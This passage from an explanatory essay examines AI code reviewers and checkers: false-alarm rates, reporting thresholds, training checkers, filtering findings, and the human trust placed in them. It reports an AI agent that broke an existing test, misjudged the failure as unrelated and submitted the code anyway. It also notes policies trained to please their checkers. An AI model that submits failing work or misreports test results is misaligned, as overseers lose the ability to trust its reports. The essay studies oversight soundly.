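Labelling the new designs by the checker's own requirement avoided most of the damage, but one checker still got much worse because the trained policy produced too few violations for it to learn from. Mixing in designs from the untrained policy prevented the decline in every case. The checkers were small models, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment with a large language model as the checker.

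The remedy is to test a checker on the kind of failure it is meant to catch. Finding enough fresh examples can be slow. At a *q* of 0.96, only one failure in 25 is a formatting failure, so a team would have to sort about 2,500 failed answers to collect 100 of them. The team can instead save failures from earlier policies or plant new ones, and run the checker on them after each round of training. Old failures can be easier to detect than a new policy's errors, so the team also needs an expert to examine a sample of the new policy's work, including answers that the checker accepted.

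## False alarms and the work of following them up

An evaluator that reads everything will flag some sound work as flawed, and somebody has to separate those false alarms from the real findings. In the example of the thousand changes, suppose the 100 flaws lie in 100 different changes, leaving 900 clean ones, and each reading raises a false alarm on 5% of the clean changes. One pass then gives 42 real findings and 45 false alarms, a precision of 48%.

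When the evaluator reads more changes, it raises more false alarms, but its precision doesn't fall. On a random 200 changes, it would make about eight real findings and nine false alarms, which is the same ratio. Rereading the same changes lowers precision, because the evaluator finds most of the flaws it can recognise in the early passes, while almost every clean change can still set off a new false alarm. The table assumes independent passes.

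| Passes | Real findings | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 48% |
| 2 | 61.2 | 87.8 | 41% |
| 5 | 79.6 | 203.6 | 28% |
| 10 | 86.8 | 361.1 | 19% |

The fifth pass adds about three flaws and 37 false alarms. Suppose checking a report takes 12 minutes, the same time the expert needs to read a change. Checking the reports from the first pass then takes 25 minutes per real flaw, while checking the new reports from the fifth takes nearly two and a half hours per flaw. An expert who reads 200 changes without the evaluator also spends about two and a half hours per flaw, so by the fifth pass the evaluator no longer saves the expert any time.

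The 5% is invented, but *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports rates of a similar size. Six small current models judged short Python and Java programs. They rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when also asked to explain the problem and propose a fix. Farrag then examined the 135 "correct" programs that at least one model had rejected under the fuller instructions. Of these, 77 were defective, some only at extreme numbers, and only 23 showed no defect. Correcting the labels lowered the false-alarm rates to 3.7% and 5.9%. A person sorting an evaluator's reports can likewise mistake a real flaw for a false alarm.

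### When a finding is worth reporting

Trębacz and colleagues give the rule that decides when OpenAI's code reviewer should comment as a formula, which in words is

value of reporting = P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × harm of a false alarm

The reviewer should comment only when the value is positive. Suppose that checking a comment takes 15 minutes, and that a false alarm does another 30 minutes' worth of harm through interrupted work and lost trust. Catching a minor flaw before release saves 30 minutes, and catching a severe one saves 40 hours. If the evaluator is 48% sure of its finding, the values in minutes are:

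- minor flaw: 0.48 × 30 − 15 − 0.52 × 30 = −16
- severe flaw: 0.48 × 2,400 − 15 − 0.52 × 30 = 1,121, or almost 19 hours

The evaluator should therefore report the severe flaw but not the minor one. Under these assumptions, it needs to be more than 75% sure of a minor flaw to report it, but only about 2% sure of a severe one. Even a flaw it is certain about may not be worth reporting. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook, where a correction has almost no benefit.

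The rule values each comment separately, so it can approve more comments than people have time to check. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that the software project curl stopped paying for bug reports after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. A 5% chance of a severe flaw easily passes the test above, but a small team still can't investigate hundreds of such reports. A false alarm also does more harm when people have already seen many. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues said that the first versions of a review bot were "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". In their survey, 45% of developers frequently saw AI comments that the code's author had not responded to.

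### Reviewers used in training

Far more false alarms are acceptable from a reviewer that supplies rewards during training than from one that writes to people. Nobody reads the individual verdicts, so no one spends time checking them, and a wrongly rejected answer only loses its reward. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want training checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they are over-sensitive. These checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real code often has to infer what the developer meant.

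Two hypothetical checkers illustrate the difference. The strict one rejects 95% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, and the lenient one rejects 50% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. By the formula in the section on stronger models, the strict checker gives the larger training signal, 0.65 against 0.48. But if 950 of 1,000 answers are right, a person reviewing the strict checker's rejections would find 285 false alarms and about 48 real errors, compared with 19 false alarms and 25 real errors for the lenient checker.

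This tolerance applies mainly to random false alarms. If a checker always rejects a certain harmless style, the policy will learn to avoid that style. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy its checker's criteria may become overly cautious or stilted, and they treat training the reviewer that people use as a separate task.

### Filters and the flaws they lose

The simplest filter is to raise the confidence an evaluator needs before it reports a flaw. The evaluator then reports less, like a cautious searcher in the visual search experiments, but gets no better at telling flaws from sound work. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *CR-Bench* that reviewers designed to identify every hidden issue can bury the real ones among spurious findings. A stricter threshold produces fewer spurious findings but misses more real flaws. These probably include many context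 flaws, because an evaluator that has seen only one half of a mismatch has reason to be unsure.

A team can instead run the evaluator several times and keep only the problems it reports more than once. If the thousand-change evaluator makes five independent passes and the team keeps problems reported at least twice, about 63 real findings and 20 false alarms remain, a precision of 75%. That is more real findings and fewer false alarms than a single pass produces. The real findings this rule discards are mostly harder flaws. Five passes find 20 of the 30 context flaws, but only eight of those are reported at least twice.

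The calculation fails if the evaluator keeps making the same mistake. In Agarwal's search for flaws in OpenSSL, more than 80 AI agents wrongly endorsed the claim that the library's responses to altered messages would tell an attacker whether a guess at the encryption was right. These included all ten agents assigned to review the finding. Another agent then compiled the library and ran three tests, in which two different wrong guesses produced identical responses.

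Agarwal has since required a practical test before reporting any security flaw. Reproducing a flaw is the most convincing way to filter out false alarms, but it misses flaws that appear only on unusual equipment or under heavy load, and it cannot confirm a complaint about poor design. The test can also be wrong. In one case, a test meant to show that a library leaked secret data had instead detected the test program's own calculation.

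*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes a filter for findings that come with a proposed fix. The filter runs the original program and the fixed one on the same inputs. It drops the finding if the two behave identically, since the fix was then unnecessary, or if the fixed program fails a test that the original passes. When Farrag applied this filter to Python programs, it removed 62 of 195 apparent false alarms and lost 11 of more than 2,600 real findings. The loss rose to 19 with the tests from the original study, some of which defined their checks but never ran them. These were short programs with ready-made tests, so the filter would probably lose more real findings in a large project.

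A second evaluator can try to refute what the first one found. Agarwal did this in several rounds, in which some agents argued that a flaw was real and others that it was not. A model from a different developer acted as the final critic. The process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws. Agarwal did not measure how many of the rejected flaws were real, but at least one was. The agents had unanimously dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a 174 MB file. An agent with a different assignment later found a way to trigger it with a 4.8 KB file, and Agarwal overruled the rejection.

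Ranking flaws by severity loses none of them as long as people check the whole list. If they run out of time, they miss every flaw below the point where they stopped, including any serious one the evaluator underrated.

### Repairs that break correct code

Even a correct review comment can lead to harm if the response to it introduces a bug. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which one AI agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third responded to the review. In one case, Claude Opus correctly fixed how a web browser read colour values, and the reviewer rightly pointed out that the fix had no tests. Claude Sonnet, the weaker model responding to the review, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. Sonnet noticed the failure, decided it was unrelated to the change and submitted the code.

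Imbue then took 15 tasks where the first agent's code already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues in eight of them, mostly missing tests, and the repairs broke the code in one. Across the wider experiment, the average score did not change significantly, because most repairs did not affect test results and some fixed real bugs.

Sonnet changed 46 lines of code on average when the review comments gave full explanations, compared with 19 when it saw only summaries. Opus changed 11 lines with full explanations and 9 with summaries. On one task, Sonnet changed four lines after seeing the summary, and the score stayed at 16 of 17 tests. After seeing the full explanation, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the score fell to 8. Telling the agent to act only when confident eliminated the worst failures. The experiment is small, but it suggests that a team should check what the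 repairing agent did, even when the review was right.

False alarms make automatic repair even riskier, because changing correct code can't improve it and may make it worse. In Farrag's study, 93% of the fixes for real bugs passed the tests. Among fixes for programs that had no known defect even after closer examination, 29% failed the tests or did not run (margin of error 14% to 44%). If a team applied those rates to the thousand changes and accepted every fix, one pass would repair about 39 flaws and break 13 clean changes. Five passes would repair 74 and break 59, reducing the net gain from about 26 to 15. Running the project's tests after each repair would catch some of the broken changes, though the agent in Imbue's example ran them and misread the result.

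### Microsoft's repair backlog

At Microsoft, even real findings arrived faster than engineers could fix them. ProPublica viewed the recording and slides from an internal meeting in mid-May 2026. In April alone, Anthropic's Mythos model had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. The engineers planned to fix the critical flaws first, turn to the important ones in August, and then start on roughly 300 "moderate" ones. Mythos had also found hundreds of critical or important flaws in other popular products, and most of those still had no fix.

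A manager at the meeting said of the flaws, "They're not profound and exotic, but they're real." That description fits an advantage in breadth, since many of the flaws may have needed only a careful reader to find them. Other models could find such flaws too, which explains the urgency. The managers treated 31 May as the date when the rest of the world would have caught up.

Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic and a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, objects to leaving the milder flaws for later, because an attacker may be able to combine four of them into a severe attack. Microsoft replied that it has long taken such combinations into account. Checking every combination by hand would be hard, because 300 flaws form about 330 million groups of four. Almost all of those groups would be useless to an attacker, but rating each flaw's severity separately cannot identify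 the exceptions.

Microsoft has since released far more fixes. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the company's monthly update covered just over 200 flaws in June and about 600 in July, and that Microsoft attributed the growth to AI-aided discoveries. ProPublica reports that only seven of the July fixes were for flaws rated low or moderate. Krebs on Security counted more than 1,400 fixes in October and almost 1,100 in November. These totals show that Microsoft can repair flaws much faster than it did in spring. They don't show whether the backlog is shrinking, because the company declined to say how many of the flaws from the presentation it had fixed.

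### Twice the code and the same attention

He and colleagues studied a software company whose 802 developers set out to double their output, and it ran short of reviewers in a similar way. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown by half. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

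The share of pull requests on which human reviewers left written comments fell from 39% to 21%. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, reviewers were commenting on roughly two thirds more of them than before. The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Reviewers apparently gave the same amount of attention as before but spread it over much more code.

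The company's low rate of reverted changes doesn't prove that this was harmless. He and colleagues point out that counting reverts and quick follow-up fixes misses many defects and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than comparable human-written ones to get from first human review to approval and merging, without more rounds of revision. The study covers one company with unusually generous access to AI tools.

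Evidence from public projects is mixed. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As these reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. But Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written code. Both trends could be real if people now review more changes but review each one less thoroughly.

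### Trust in a clean review

People may look less carefully when an evaluator reports nothing. One developer surveyed for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) expected colleagues to assume that if there were another issue, "the bot would have written it". Reviewers who assume this may miss the flaws that only a person would find. In the thousand-change example, the expert finds about nine flaws that the evaluator misses, including all the purpose flaws that anyone catches.

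The most direct measurement comes from a pilot study in medicine, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, in which radiologists looked for lung cancer on chest X-rays. They missed 2.7% of the abnormal cases without AI, and between 20.7% and 33.0% when an AI result wrongly marked the case as normal. If a clean review lowered the expert's detection rate as much as the worst of these conditions did, the expert would miss about three of the nine flaws.

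It is unclear how well experience protects readers of medical scans from being misled by wrong AI results. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that false alarms swayed inexperienced readers but did not change the ratings of very experienced ones, though the study had only nine readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with 27 radiologists, in which wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly from 82.3% to 45.5%. The simulated AI system had been right on the first ten cases, which may have made the readers trust it more than they would at work.

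People can also be more sceptical of AI than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to correct a wrong first opinion if it came from AI than if it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8%, against 85.0% when a person did), because the AI raised more false alarms.

There is little evidence on how a clean AI code review, one with no comments, affects human reviewers. The closest experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), used ChatGPT reviews that did contain comments. In it, 29 developers completed 72 reviews of programs with planted flaws, either starting from a ChatGPT review or working alone. The ChatGPT reviews identified 42% of the flaws on average, but developers who started from them found a median of 50%, the same as those who worked alone. Developers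 given a ChatGPT review mostly focused on the lines it had commented on, and they saved no time. The model is old, and a partial review may affect people differently from an empty one. A direct test would give reviewers the same flawed code with either a clean AI review or none, and count how many flaws each group found.

AI evaluators can also rely too heavily on what a tool reports. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave language models C and C++ functions and notes from an automatic code analyser, some of them deliberately false. When a note falsely stated that a safety check was present, the models' detection rate for real vulnerabilities was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same operations. When a note falsely stated that a check was missing, accuracy never fell significantly, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Telling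 the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Having the model verify each note separately recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and could have been chance.

A team that uses a second evaluator could therefore show it the problems the first one flagged, but not what the first one judged to be fine. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* suggests a similar precaution for human reviewers, who would see the AI's comments only after submitting their own. This keeps their judgement independent but loses any time the AI might have saved them.
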